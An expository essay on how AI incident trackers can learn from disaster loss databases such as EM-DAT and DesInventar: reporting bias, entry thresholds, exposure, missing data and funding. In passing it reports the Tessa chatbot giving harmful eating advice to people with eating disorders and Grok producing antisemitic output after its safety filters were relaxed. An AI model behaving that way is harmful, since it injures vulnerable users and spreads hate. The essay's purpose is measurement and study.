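# Standardised accounting of harms from AI systems: lessons from disaster loss databases

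## What disaster databases and AI incident trackers count

An AI incident tracker is a public database of events in which an AI system played some part in harm to people, property or the environment. The totals in these trackers keep rising. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID), which catalogues news reports of such events, recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. The increase in recorded incidents may not measure how dangerous AI is becoming.

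The curve could have three sources, though. AI systems may do more harm each time someone uses them, people may use them more, or people may report a larger share of the harm. Written as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events that reach the database

The 2025 total is 55% above the 2024 total. If use of AI doubled over that year and the share of harm reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If use and harm both stayed the same and newspapers covered more of the harm, the whole rise came from reporting. Nobody can distinguish these cases using the totals alone. They call for different responses, because wider use hurts more people even when the product is no worse, whereas a rise in reporting involves no additional harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the confusion between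 more harmful AI and more widely deployed AI as a basic problem of the field, and proposes estimating exposure and harm separately.

The share of harm that gets reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that public attention to AI tends to grow along with its use, so reports can increase faster than harm does. Once AI has become routine, reporters may lose interest in individual failures, and reports may then increase more slowly than harm. Uneven reporting also affects comparisons between companies. Databases that depend on the press overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that the share of missed incidents may differ for companies with less coverage.

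Disaster researchers also face this puzzle. In *Recording Disaster Losses*, a study for the European Commission, De Groeve, Poljansek and Ehrlich (2013) asked whether the rise in recorded disasters came from more careful reporting, more frequent and severe natural events, or more people and property exposed to them. They judged the existing records inadequate to settle the question, and blamed differing purposes, missing definitions, the lack of a standard way to collect data, and a shortage of laws and money to support the work. *Mapping of relevant damage and loss databases and data reporting initiatives* (Menoni, Romao and colleagues, 2025) traces such complaints back to 1943, when the geographer Gilbert White discussed the poor state of American flood data in his doctoral thesis. Disaster researchers have not solved the problem, but they have had eighty years to document the flaws in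 their records.

### What loss data are for

The standard definitions in disaster work come from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016). Experts nominated by governments wrote them to accompany the Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement on reducing disaster losses by 2030. They define a disaster loss database as a systematic collection of records of disasters and the resulting damage, losses and other effects.

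De Groeve and colleagues describe three uses for disaster loss records. Loss accounting means adding up deaths, damage and money lost, so that a mayor or a finance ministry can see where losses fall and whether they are growing. At the time of their study, an EU member state could qualify for help from the EU Solidarity Fund once its estimated losses passed €3 billion or 0.6% of its GDP. Disaster forensics is the search for causes. After a small earthquake with a handful of deaths, an engineer needs to know whether the victims died under collapsed walls or of heart attacks, because only the collapsed walls are an engineering problem. Risk modelling needs finer detail. A single tsunami floods different stretches of coast to different heights, so a modeller checking a forecast needs the exact position of each damaged house.

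Menoni and colleagues add that international agreements create a need for loss data. Governments have to measure their progress against the Sendai targets. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, loss figures are relevant to compensation for countries that did nothing to cause global warming. That use also requires showing how much of the loss climate change caused.

These uses require different data. A few hundred well-documented cases can teach a lot about causes, even if they are unrepresentative, but measuring a trend requires a record that is complete or misses events at a known and steady rate. AIID began as a collection for learning from cases. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies repeated the same mistakes because nobody kept a "collective memory" of failures. Stanford HAI now charts the same collection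 as a yearly count, which requires a much more consistent record.

Incentives are also a problem. De Groeve and colleagues noticed that the local offices best placed to record disaster losses in detail gain little from national totals. AI companies are in much the same position, since they hold the logs but a public total mostly benefits other people.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, event and loss

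For a town beside a river, one *hazard* is flooding. The UN defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. A *hazardous event* is the occurrence of a hazard in a particular place over a particular period, such as a flood in the town from 3 to 6 March. *Exposure* is the people and property that the hazard could reach, here 2,000 houses on the flood plain and their residents. *Vulnerability* is the conditions that make the same flood do more damage to some than to others, such as mud-brick walls or a resident's inability to climb stairs.

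The *losses* are the harm the flood caused: four deaths, 300 ruined houses, and the income the town lost while its cannery was closed. The value of the houses is a direct loss, while the cannery's lost income is an indirect loss. Indirect losses can appear months later and well outside the flooded area, which makes them much harder to measure.

If the town builds another 2,000 similar houses on the flood plain, an identical flood will do roughly twice the damage. A researcher with only the loss figures would conclude that floods were getting worse. If the researcher also knew how many houses were exposed, they would find that the loss per house was steady and that total losses had risen because of the town's planning decisions.

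The vocabulary also applies to AI, though imperfectly. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, describe a chatbot called Tessa, which the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down in 2023. Its developers had meant it to offer healthy eating tips, but it reportedly gave advice that could harm the people who came to it for help. The hazard is the chatbot's bad eating advice. The exposure is the people who wrote to it, or the number of conversations they had. Their eating disorders are the vulnerability, since the same tip on a cookery site would probably hurt few readers. The event is the series of bad conversations up to the chatbot's withdrawal. The loss would be a measured worsening in somebody's health, but Dixon and Frase mention none. AIID still has an entry for the case, so a count of its entries includes some events with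 no known loss.

Exposure is often the hardest of these to fill in for AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries substitutes. For self-driving cars, it uses the number of autonomous miles in California's motor vehicle records as the denominator. For deepfakes (AI-made fake images, video or audio of real people), it uses the number of stars (public bookmarks) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given the main open-source programs, discounted for age. Mileage is a fair measure of exposure, but stars measure programmers' interest, and how that relates to the number of fake videos that reach the public is unknown.

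### Two meanings of "hazard"

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "hazard" differently in its AI terminology. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses "AI incident" to mean an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, so near misses count as AI hazards.

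In disaster work, "hazard" means the source of a danger, so flooding is a hazard whether or not it has harmed anyone. In the OECD scheme, the word refers to the stage before harm occurs. Tessa's advice was an AI hazard for as long as nobody came to harm from it, and it would have led to an AI incident once a patient relapsed because of it. The distinction is not strict. Perset and Aranda also count elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards, which comes close to the disaster sense, and they based their definition of an "AI disaster" partly on the UN's definition of a disaster. From here on, "hazard" by itself has the disaster meaning, and "AI hazard" has the OECD's.

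Definitions of "incident" also vary. The OECD reserves the word for harm that has happened, whereas AIID includes alleged harm and near harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

### The main databases

Researchers at the University of Louvain (UCLouvain) in Belgium maintain EM-DAT, the best-known global disaster database, which covers more than 26,000 mass disasters since 1900. National institutions use DesInventar to record losses by event and district. A Latin American research network created it, and UN agencies now support it and are developing a replacement. Reinsurers such as Munich Re and Swiss Re keep their own databases, which emphasise property damage and business interruption.

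Among the AI trackers, AIID takes submissions from the public, and human editors check them before publication. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which automatically collects events from news sources in several languages. The AIAAIC Repository, an independent project that began in 2019, covers controversies about AI and algorithms as well as incidents. All three depend heavily on what journalists choose to report.

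### Aviation, medicine and software security as models

The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) took aviation as their model. The database's page *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits the industry's shared accident records with part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Airlines know how many miles their passengers fly, so a change in deaths can be converted into a change in risk, but AI has no comparable measure of use. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts the specialist teams behind American aviation records with AI databases, which span many industries and have no investigators to send. Aviation also has clear definitions of an accident and an incident, whereas AIID's editors work from a rule set that grows as new cases come in.

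In drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects of drugs already on sale. It helps a great deal that the reports concern a named, licensed product. Hospital data show how much a total can depend on the reporting rule. Dixon and Frase cite an analysis in which New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the same state over a similar period. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the voluntary system covered events involving death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. But it is hard to explain a more than sixtyfold difference by definitions alone.

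A similar jump followed a rule change for cars. American road-safety officials investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 they ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and by May 2023 they had 522 on record. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 42 were investigations and the 522 were reports, and more of these cars may also have been on the road. A trend drawn from them would reflect the reporting order as much as the safety of the cars.

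Software security has public lists of vulnerabilities, such as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which the non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. These lists count flaws, including those no attacker ever used. They are useful to people repairing the software but don't measure how much harm anyone suffered.

All of these systems operate within a sector where someone can specify who should report and to whom. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some aviation reporting comes with limited immunity from enforcement, which makes sense only where an enforcer exists. AI, by contrast, is used in cars, hospitals, banks and courts, and by teenagers at home, under different regulators or none.

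Disaster databases are the more useful model here. The UN's hazard definitions include earthquakes, storms, epidemics, dam failures and chemical spills, and the Sendai Framework covers small and large disasters, whether sudden or slow. No manufacturer has a duty to report a flood. Compilers of global databases have to piece the record together from governments, UN agencies, aid organisations, insurers and the press, in countries whose capacity to count deaths varies widely. AI trackers have to compile their records in the same way, but from more limited sources.

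### Where the comparison is weak

AI products change from month to month, sometimes without a change of name, whereas a flood in 1950 and a flood in 2020 are the same kind of event. Stanford HAI recounts that in July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began producing antisemitic language and praise for Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. An exposure figure for "Grok users in 2025" would combine people who faced quite different hazards. Categories also go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a classification of AI methods that predates the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Revising the categories fixes this but makes the new figures no longer comparable with those from earlier years.

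Some AI harm is also deliberate. Stanford HAI describes fraudsters who used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him, and some of the fans sent money. Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as a use of AI, so such a case is an AI incident. Disaster statistics are less helpful for deliberate harm, because the UN definition of a hazard excludes armed conflict and most of the methods were developed for processes without intent, such as floods. A fraudster blocked by a better filter on one platform will try another, so the count on the first platform will fall without any fall in fraud overall.

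The idea of a hazardous event depends on a place and a date, which some AI harms lack. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms which build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Drought also develops slowly and has no obvious first day, but it has a region where officials can measure rainfall and harvests. A chatbot's users may live in a hundred countries and have only the product in common. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm that one model does to many people, or in many separate deployments, should count as one incident or many. The same harm could therefore add one incident or several thousand to the yearly total.

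## EM-DAT: entry thresholds and reporting bias in a global record

Like the editors of AI trackers, EM-DAT's staff compile their records from reports published by others. A small team at the University of Louvain's Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) has done this since 1988 and has also added events from before then. UN agencies and climate researchers widely cite the totals, and the team has been open about their flaws.

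### From a news report to a row

In November 2025 long rains, made worse by Tropical Storm Senyar, flooded southern Thailand. Suppose EM-DAT's staff first heard of the flood from a news agency's report of a few deaths. Under the working rules in EM-DAT's *Protocols*, a database manager would open a private entry. The manager makes it public once at least two sources confirm that the event meets one of these criteria:

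- at least ten people are dead or missing;
- at least 100 people are injured, homeless or otherwise affected;
- the government has declared an emergency or called for international assistance.

EM-DAT excludes a flood that kills nine people and drives 90 from their homes unless the government declares an emergency or asks for help. For older events without figures, staff may instead accept a description such as "the worst disaster in a country or region". The hazard must also be unintended.

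*EM-DAT* (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, 2025), the database team's fullest account of its methods, lists the sources behind the entries for 2000 to 2023. Agence France-Presse, which the team pays to access, supplied figures for 9,366 entries, three times as many as the next source, the insurance broker Aon. The agency is especially important for smaller disasters. The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation is strongest on the number of people affected, and reinsurers on damage. The public table does not name the source of any figure, so readers cannot look up where a death toll came from. The team withholds the sources for legal reasons and to stay out of political disputes.

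Sources often disagree. Managers generally prefer a national report to a local one, a later report to an earlier one, and a research institute or government to a newspaper, but they may override these preferences. In EM-DAT's example, one report gives 200 deaths, while a news article cites regional authorities who put the toll at 243 dead and missing. The manager may choose 243 because its precision suggests an actual count. But precision is a weak guide to accuracy, and the two figures may not conflict, since only the second includes the missing.

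EM-DAT staff also convert vague reports into numbers. If a source mentions "thousands affected", they enter 2,000, the smallest number the phrase allows. If it gives the number of families or houses, they estimate the number of people from regional demographic statistics. According to EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content*, they choose the value for each field separately, so one row may combine a UN figure for people affected with a reinsurer's figure for damage.

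The loss fields cover people and money. Total deaths include missing people whom officials presume dead. Total affected is the sum of the injured, the homeless and others who needed immediate assistance. The money fields are total damage, insured damage and reconstruction costs, each given both in dollars at the time and adjusted for US inflation. For example, a loss of $1 million in 2019 is about $1,075,000 in 2021 prices.

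The team's annual report, *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), lists 276 deaths, 4 million people affected and $15.6 billion in damage for the Thai floods. It describes the death toll as a lower bound and warns that the damage figure could fall, because it includes indirect effects on Thailand's GDP. Staff review every entry at the start of the following year and can revise it later, so figures for the most recent year are the most likely to change.

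Each row covers one country, so a disaster that hits several countries can rank lower than its total impact would place it. Hurricane Melissa affected 7.6 million people in Haiti, Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica in October 2025. It would have ranked about fourth that year by people affected if counted as a single event, but it does not appear in the top ten because its total is divided among the four countries.

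### Biases other than time

*When Do Losses Count?* (Gall, Borden and Cutter, 2009) compared American losses from 1960 to 2005 in four databases: EM-DAT; NATHAN, a public extract from Munich Re's records; SHELDUS, a county-level database at the University of South Carolina; and the US government's Storm Events database. The paper described six biases, and EM-DAT's staff adopted the list for *Known Issues and Limitations*, the part of their documentation that warns users about the data. Bias over time is discussed last because it has misled readers the most and needs a longer explanation.

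Some types of hazard reach the record more reliably than others (*hazard bias*). The US National Weather Service had to put a dollar figure on every flood, even if it was a guess, but could leave the figure blank for other hazards. Droughts, which last for months and destroy few buildings, accounted for less than 7% of American losses in EM-DAT, NATHAN and SHELDUS. Gall and colleagues could not tell whether droughts cost little or officials had failed to record their cost. EM-DAT's coverage of disease is also weak. PreventionWeb's *What makes an epidemic a disaster*, a summary of a survey of experts, attributes this to the lack of a standard definition of an epidemic disaster. The EM-DAT team has always excluded pandemics, including Covid-19.

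Entry rules exclude small events, and journalists overlook many small events that would qualify (*threshold bias*). For 1960 to 2005, Gall and colleagues found 623 American records in EM-DAT and more than 400,000 in SHELDUS. SHELDUS files losses by county, which explains part of the gap. But the missing events also affect loss totals. In 1962, 1975, 1980, 1990 and 2001, years with few or no major disasters, SHELDUS showed higher losses than EM-DAT, even though the SHELDUS compilers estimate conservatively.

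*Accounting bias* arises because people record some kinds of loss more often than others. Delforge and colleagues report that only about 20% of EM-DAT entries have a figure for economic damage. Insured losses are easier to find than uninsured ones because an insurer has paid a claim, and this makes hazards covered by ordinary policies look more costly. All three databases with comparable totals ranked hurricanes and tropical storms first among American hazards by cost. NATHAN ranked earthquakes second, SHELDUS severe weather and EM-DAT floods, so a government using them to set spending priorities would get a different ranking from each.

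Gall and colleagues used *geographic bias* mainly for changes in borders and reporting areas. Anyone compiling a century of disaster losses for Croatia, for example, has to estimate its share of the losses that databases list under Yugoslavia. EM-DAT's staff use the term more broadly, for differences in how well countries report. Their main example is heatwaves. Of the 275 that EM-DAT lists between 2000 and 2024, 32% occurred in seven countries: Japan, India, Pakistan, the United States, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom.

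That percentage overstates the reporting bias, because the seven countries contain more than a quarter of the world's people. Belgium's place on the list is better evidence of the bias. It has about 12 million inhabitants and a mild climate, while the record omits most heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa. Belgium can estimate its heat deaths because it registers deaths reliably. Heat usually kills by worsening heart disease and other common conditions, so few death certificates mention it. Statisticians have to estimate the toll as *excess mortality*, meaning deaths above the number expected for the period, and many hot countries lack the registers to do so.

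Even where registers exist, the estimates arrive late. The annual report for 2025 counted 16,607 deaths from all natural hazards worldwide, about 30 of them (0.2%) in Europe. A footnote cites a provisional estimate of 16,469 preventable heat deaths in European cities that summer, which would almost double the world total if added.

*Systemic bias* comes from differences in how each database's compilers work. A federal data centre put the losses from Hurricane Katrina as high as $125 billion, while SHELDUS, whose compilers always take the lowest estimate when sources conflict, had about $80 billion. Until 1995 the weather service recorded tornado damage in bands, such as $5,000 to $50,000. SHELDUS used the bottom of each band, while researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research used the geometric mean, about $15,800 in this example. Both groups started from the same government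 publication, but for 1950 to 2006 SHELDUS's total was $27.1 billion and the researchers' was $47.3 billion.

EM-DAT also inherits differences between its sources. EM-DAT's *General Issues* describes an imaginary heatwave that crosses a border. One country might include deaths from wildfires and air pollution during the heatwave in its toll, while the other leaves them out. EM-DAT would record both figures as reported because it has no model to correct for the difference.

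EM-DAT and DesInventar, the two open databases intended to cover the whole world, do not agree well either. EM-DAT's documentation cites a systematic comparison of the two by Panwar and Sen (2020), *Disaster damage records of EM-DAT and DesInventar*, among the studies showing that EM-DAT correlates poorly with other databases. DesInventar has much lower entry criteria, and its coverage depends on which governments contribute. A researcher could correct for a constant gap, such as DesInventar always showing 30% more damage. But when the gap varies, a country may look better or worse than its neighbour depending on the database.

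### Why recorded disasters rise from the 1960s

The World Meteorological Organization reported in 2019 that disasters had increased fivefold over 50 years, from 711 in 1970–1979 to 3,536 in 2000–2009. Other UN bodies made similar claims, and the BBC and *The Economist* repeated them. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* (2024) traces these claims to EM-DAT and argues that the number of reported disasters did rise this much, but the number of actual disasters probably did not.

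The rise in recorded disasters begins in the 1960s, when people began to collect the data. The US government set up its Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance in 1964. In 1973 that office started compiling disaster records and CRED opened in Belgium. CRED took over the database in 1988. Over the same decades, satellites, personal computers and the web made it much easier for someone in Brussels to learn about a landslide in Nepal. CRED's researchers warned as early as 2004 that their graph mainly showed how the recording of disasters had developed.

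The size of the recorded events provides a test of this explanation. An earthquake that killed 5,000 people would have made the news in 1950, but a flood that killed 15 might not have. Better reporting should therefore add mostly small events. Alimonti and Mariani (2024) counted EM-DAT events below several death tolls, from 200 to 5,000, and found that events with fewer than 200 deaths increased greatly in the 1980s and 1990s. Our World in Data repeated the analysis without epidemics and found the same pattern.

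This is good evidence that reporting improved, but it cannot show that better reporting explains the whole rise. Better warnings and stronger buildings may also have increased the number of small events, because some disasters that would once have killed thousands now kill dozens. Population growth also puts more people in the way of floods and storms. EM-DAT's staff attribute the dominant trend to better technology and new data-gathering initiatives, and say it is difficult to draw conclusions from it about climate change, population growth or disaster management.

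The EM-DAT team strongly recommends leaving out data from before 2000 when analysing trends, and since September 2023 it has marked those rows "Historic". The yearly number of recorded disasters shows no clear increase after 2000. The team recorded 358 in 2025, against an average of 377 for 2005 to 2024. Delforge and colleagues also suggest dropping events with few deaths, since the largest events are the most likely to have been recorded in every decade. This makes comparisons between decades more reliable but leaves out small disasters.

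Reporting continued to change after 2000. EM-DAT's staff stopped using *Lloyd's Casualty Magazine* in 2009, two humanitarian sources in 2015 and a reinsurance broker's library in 2016. In 2019 they began systematically checking the European Commission's humanitarian office, and the contribution from American and EU sources rose noticeably that year. AI trackers' editorial rules are still changing, so their records could drift in the same way.

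### Missing values and zeros

An event can enter the database with most of its losses blank. In *Human and economic impacts of natural disasters*, Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf (2022) calculated the share of events with no value in each field, for disasters from natural hazards between 1990 and 2020. They used a fuller version of EM-DAT than the public can download. Reconstruction costs were missing for 96.2% of events, insured damage for 88.1% and total damage for 41.5%. The fields for human losses were much more complete, with missing rates from 1.3% for total deaths up to 22.3%.

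Jones and colleagues then asked whether the gaps were random. If they were, a researcher could delete the incomplete rows and lose only some precision. Jones and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the probability that a field was empty depended on the year, the type of disaster and the country's income group. For the total damage field, they also included the number of deaths.

Damage figures were more likely to be missing for lower-income countries, for deadlier disasters, and for droughts, epidemics and extreme temperatures. Deleting the incomplete rows therefore leaves a sample that over-represents rich countries and short, sudden events. According to Our World in Data, only 13% of disasters in Africa between 2000 and 2019 had any economic loss on record.

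Figures for deaths and people affected, by contrast, were less likely to be missing in lower-income countries than in high-income ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is because governments hoping for international aid have reason to report how many people need it. They did not test this directly, but it fits with the better coverage of human losses in general.

Missing data were also more common after 2002, in both the human and the economic fields. Excluding pre-2000 data therefore helps with counts of events but does not make the loss figures complete. Better reporting may now bring more small disasters into the record, and the cost of many of them may never be estimated.

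Jones and colleagues found only 1.3% of death totals missing, but 60% of the events in their data had zero reported deaths. An older version of EM-DAT's *Frequently asked questions* warned that a "0" was not a value and could mean that no information was available. If some of Jones and colleagues' zeros meant this, the true rate of missing values was higher. In the public table, EM-DAT's staff leave a cell empty both when a disaster had no impact of that kind and when the impact is unknown. Our World in Data tried to reproduce the 1.3% from this table and found 30% of the cells for deaths blank, with no way to separate events without deaths from those with unreported deaths.

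Suppose a database lists five floods, three with damage figures of $10 million, $20 million and $30 million and two with the figure left blank. Reading the blanks as zero gives an average of $12 million. Leaving them out gives $20 million, which is correct only if damage from the other two floods also averaged $20 million. If both struck poor districts where nobody had insurance, $20 million could be too high because the houses were worth less, or too low because many more of them may have collapsed.

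Jones and colleagues reviewed the 20 most-cited empirical studies that used EM-DAT and found that eight did not mention missing data. Half tried to account for it, mostly with improvised methods. One study filled gaps with zeros, and another used the average of the known values. EM-DAT (2024) states in a note on missing data that the database contains only reported figures and leaves any estimation to users. A more recent study, *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, uses only reported values on the grounds that no validated method exists for filling the gaps without bias. This cautious approach leaves the data biased towards well-documented events.

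Drought deaths are the clearest case of missing values that can be mistaken for zeros. The 2025 annual report cautions that its null values reflect what sources reported, and that sources do not usually report deaths from drought. It also cites an estimate of about 71,100 excess deaths during 30 months of drought and famine in Somalia between 2021 and 2024, around 40% of them among children under five. Reading the nulls as zeros would make drought look like one of the least deadly natural hazards.

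### Who pays for the record

The World Health Organization and the Belgian government supported EM-DAT at its launch. From 1999 the main sponsor was USAID, the American foreign aid agency. In *EM-DAT*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Dunne (2026) reports that the database cost about €300,000 a year to run and that USAID paid 90% of this. EM-DAT's director, the epidemiologist Niko Speybroeck, told Dunne that USAID asked only that the data be kept open. In February 2025, as the Trump administration dismantled USAID, Speybroeck received a letter ending the funding.

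The team kept working but cut back. In January 2026, Speybroeck's roadmap for the database, *2025* (2026), announced that the yearly meeting of its scientific advisers would be paused and that a new board would help find funding. Non-commercial users would keep free access, while the team tried to earn more from commercial subscriptions and a planned premium service. In March, four climate scientists published an open letter, *The World's collective disaster memory must be preserved* (2026), warning that the database might close. More than 4,000 academics and students had signed it by late May, when Speybroeck reported "positive signals" from possible funders but no written commitments.

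In June 2026, Speybroeck, Noy, Kettner and colleagues called for a consortium of governments, foundations, universities and companies to replace EM-DAT's single donor (*The emergency events database, EM-DAT, must be preserved as a global public good*). Several of them work on EM-DAT, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their argument about continuity is sound. Much of a long record's value comes from the same people applying the same rules every year. If a smaller team missed more minor floods, the count would drop, and readers could mistake this for a real decline in floods. The database was still running in November 2026, when EM-DAT's *Introduction* listed a new licence agreement among the month's changes.

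Other disaster records have also lost support. Milko and Arasu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Climate disasters are growing. So are cuts to programs that prepare for them*, that the American aid cuts closed a Himalayan programme that had helped to provide more than 170 public data sets on glaciers, disasters and vulnerability. In May 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) stopped updating its list of billion-dollar disasters, which had run for more than two decades. The non-profit Climate Central later revived it. Pielke (2024), in *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"*, describes the list as a yearly count, from 1980 onwards, of weather disasters that cost over $1 billion after adjustment for inflation.

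Politicians and reporters liked the list, but it had serious faults as a measure of trends. Gall and colleagues objected that its compilers merged direct, indirect, insured and uninsured losses into one total that nobody could verify. The threshold also distorts trends, because adjusting for inflation does not account for growth. As people build more houses along a coast, the same hurricane becomes more likely to cause $1 billion in losses.

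Correcting an imperfect record is easier than reconstructing a missing one. American officials had collected data on flood losses regularly since the 1930s, but they stopped from 1980 to 1982 after a cut in federal funding. Researchers' later estimates of the damage in those three years vary widely.

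## DesInventar in Colombia: what small events add up to

Even with secure funding, EM-DAT would still omit floods and landslides that do not meet its entry criteria. In the early 1990s some Latin American researchers suspected that, over the years, these small events together might do as much harm as the few large ones. In 1994 the disaster research network La RED developed DesInventar, which let them test this.

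DesInventar is a method and software that a team in each country uses to build a national database from newspapers and official files. The method's guide, DesInventar (2021), covers disasters of all magnitudes, so an entry can be as minor as one destroyed house or five people who lost a crop to frost. EM-DAT's staff record a flood once per country, while DesInventar's compilers make an entry for each municipality with losses. A flood that damages 40 Colombian municipalities therefore appears once in EM-DAT and 40 times in DesInventar.

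### The Colombian study

Marulanda, Cardona and Barbat tested the hypothesis on Colombia's database, which the seismological observatory OSSO has maintained since 1994. They used its 19,202 entries for 1971 to 2002.

Until 1995 the compilers worked mostly from newspapers, especially the national dailies *El Tiempo* and *El Espectador*. They read regional papers only for some areas, including Medellín and Manizales, so the record is fuller there. From 1995 their main source was the government's disaster directorate, which registers only events that need national support. Small towns and poor departments probably need that support more often than big cities, so their events are more likely to be recorded after the change. The remote Amazon and Orinoco regions are almost absent from the record in both periods.

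Marulanda and colleagues first cleaned the data. They excluded people who had only lost a public service temporarily, such as 1.5 million residents of Medellín during a two-hour power cut. Where an entry listed damaged houses but no people, they assumed one family per house. About 35% of entries describe some losses only in words, so the totals probably miss some damage.

They counted losses as "small and moderate" by leaving out a municipality's losses above 500 deaths, 1,500 injuries, 2,500 destroyed houses, 4,500 damaged houses or 80,000 hectares of damaged crops. These limits are so high that a town's loss of 400 people in an earthquake would count as small or moderate. The total also includes losses in the less damaged towns around the centre of a major earthquake.

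The table compares the results with two of Colombia's worst disasters. The money figures are in the prices of the time.

| Loss | Small and moderate events, 1971–2002 | Nevado del Ruiz eruption, 1985 | Quindío earthquake, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 9,475 | 24,442 | 1,862 |
| People affected | 1,745,531 | 232,546 | 160,336 |
| Destroyed houses | 93,160 | 5,402 | 35,949 |
| Damaged crops (hectares) | 2,174,713 | 11,000 | not available |
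| Estimated losses (US$ million) | 1,653 | 246 | 1,591 |

The hypothesis holds up well for houses and people affected but less well for deaths. Small events killed five times as many people as the earthquake but only 39% as many as the eruption.

The $1.65 billion is a rough estimate that covers only houses and crops. Marulanda and colleagues priced each destroyed house as a basic unit of social housing, counted four damaged houses as one destroyed house, and multiplied the damaged cropland by an average price per hectare. Crops make up 65% of the total. Errors in the area of damaged cropland may have inflated the total, while leaving out roads, bridges, shops and factories makes it too low.

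*Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, an article in the magazine *In Development*, repeats two comparisons. DesInventar lists more than 19,000 events in Colombia, while EM-DAT lists 97, and the small events cost around seven times as much as the Nevado del Ruiz eruption. Both figures match the study but need qualifying.

The first compares municipal entries with national events. If the average disaster damaged five municipalities, DesInventar would contain about 3,800 disasters, still about 40 times EM-DAT's count.

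The second comes from dividing $1,653 million by $246 million to get 6.7. But the larger figure adds up 32 years of losses at changing prices, while the smaller one is in 1985 prices. In constant prices, Marulanda and colleagues put the small-event total at $2,249 million. Their price adjustment for the 1980s would raise the cost of the eruption to about $450 million, which lowers the ratio to about five. The ratio depends even more on which disaster is used, since the Quindío earthquake alone cost nearly as much as all the small events together.

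### Did small disasters get worse?

Estimated losses from small events rose from $166 million in the 1970s to $374 million in the 1980s and $965 million in the 1990s. *The Economic and Social Effects of Small Disasters*, an earlier paper on the same data by Marulanda, Cardona and Barbat, described these as increases of 224.6% and 257.96%. Those figures are each decade's losses as a percentage of the previous decade's, and the increases were 125% and 158%.

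Higher prices explain part of the growth. The estimates imply a price of $300 for a hectare of crops in the 1970s and $600 in the 1990s. At 1970s prices for both houses and crops, losses in the 1990s were about 3.4 times those of the 1970s, compared with 5.8 times in the published figures.

Marulanda and colleagues argued that the rise must come from worse hazards or from more people and property in vulnerable places, because data quality had been similar since the 1970s. This is doubtful, because the main source changed in 1995. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the number of damaged houses rose tenfold, while the number destroyed rose to 2.6 times its earlier level and deaths fell by 37%. The change of source could explain this pattern, because a government office that handles requests for help is more likely than a newspaper to list houses with broken roofs. Storms may also have become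 less deadly and more destructive.

The earlier paper also measures how evenly harm is spread across municipalities. Its Local Disaster Index adds up scores for deaths, people affected and financial losses, each of which is higher when the harm is spread more evenly. In five periods between 1981 and 2002, deaths were spread much more evenly than financial losses, with scores of at least 70 for deaths and below 30 for losses.

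The index fell from 144 in the early 1980s to 120 in the late 1980s, rose to 169 in the late 1990s, and fell again to 145 in 2001–2002. Marulanda and colleagues saw a clear upward trend in the index, although the last value was close to the first.

### What a threshold removes

An invented country shows how a threshold can hide most deaths while keeping all the famous disasters. Suppose it has 1,000 deadly disasters in ten years:

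| Deaths per event | Number of events | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 90 | 450 |
| 40 | 9 | 360 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |
| **All events** | **1,000** | **2,210** |

A database that requires at least ten deaths per event would include only the last ten events and their 860 deaths, or 1% of the events and 39% of the deaths. EM-DAT would include somewhat more, because some of the smaller events would qualify through the number of people affected or a declared emergency.

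Now suppose that better warnings cut the deaths in each 40-death event to nine. Deaths in the country fall by 13%, from 2,210 to 1,931. Recorded deaths fall by 42%, from 860 to 500, and recorded disasters drop from ten to one. Scaling up recorded deaths by a fixed multiplier would not correct for this, because the multiplier needed rises from 2.6 to 3.9 when warnings improve.

The same distortion can arise without a formal threshold when journalists overlook small AI harms.

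### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

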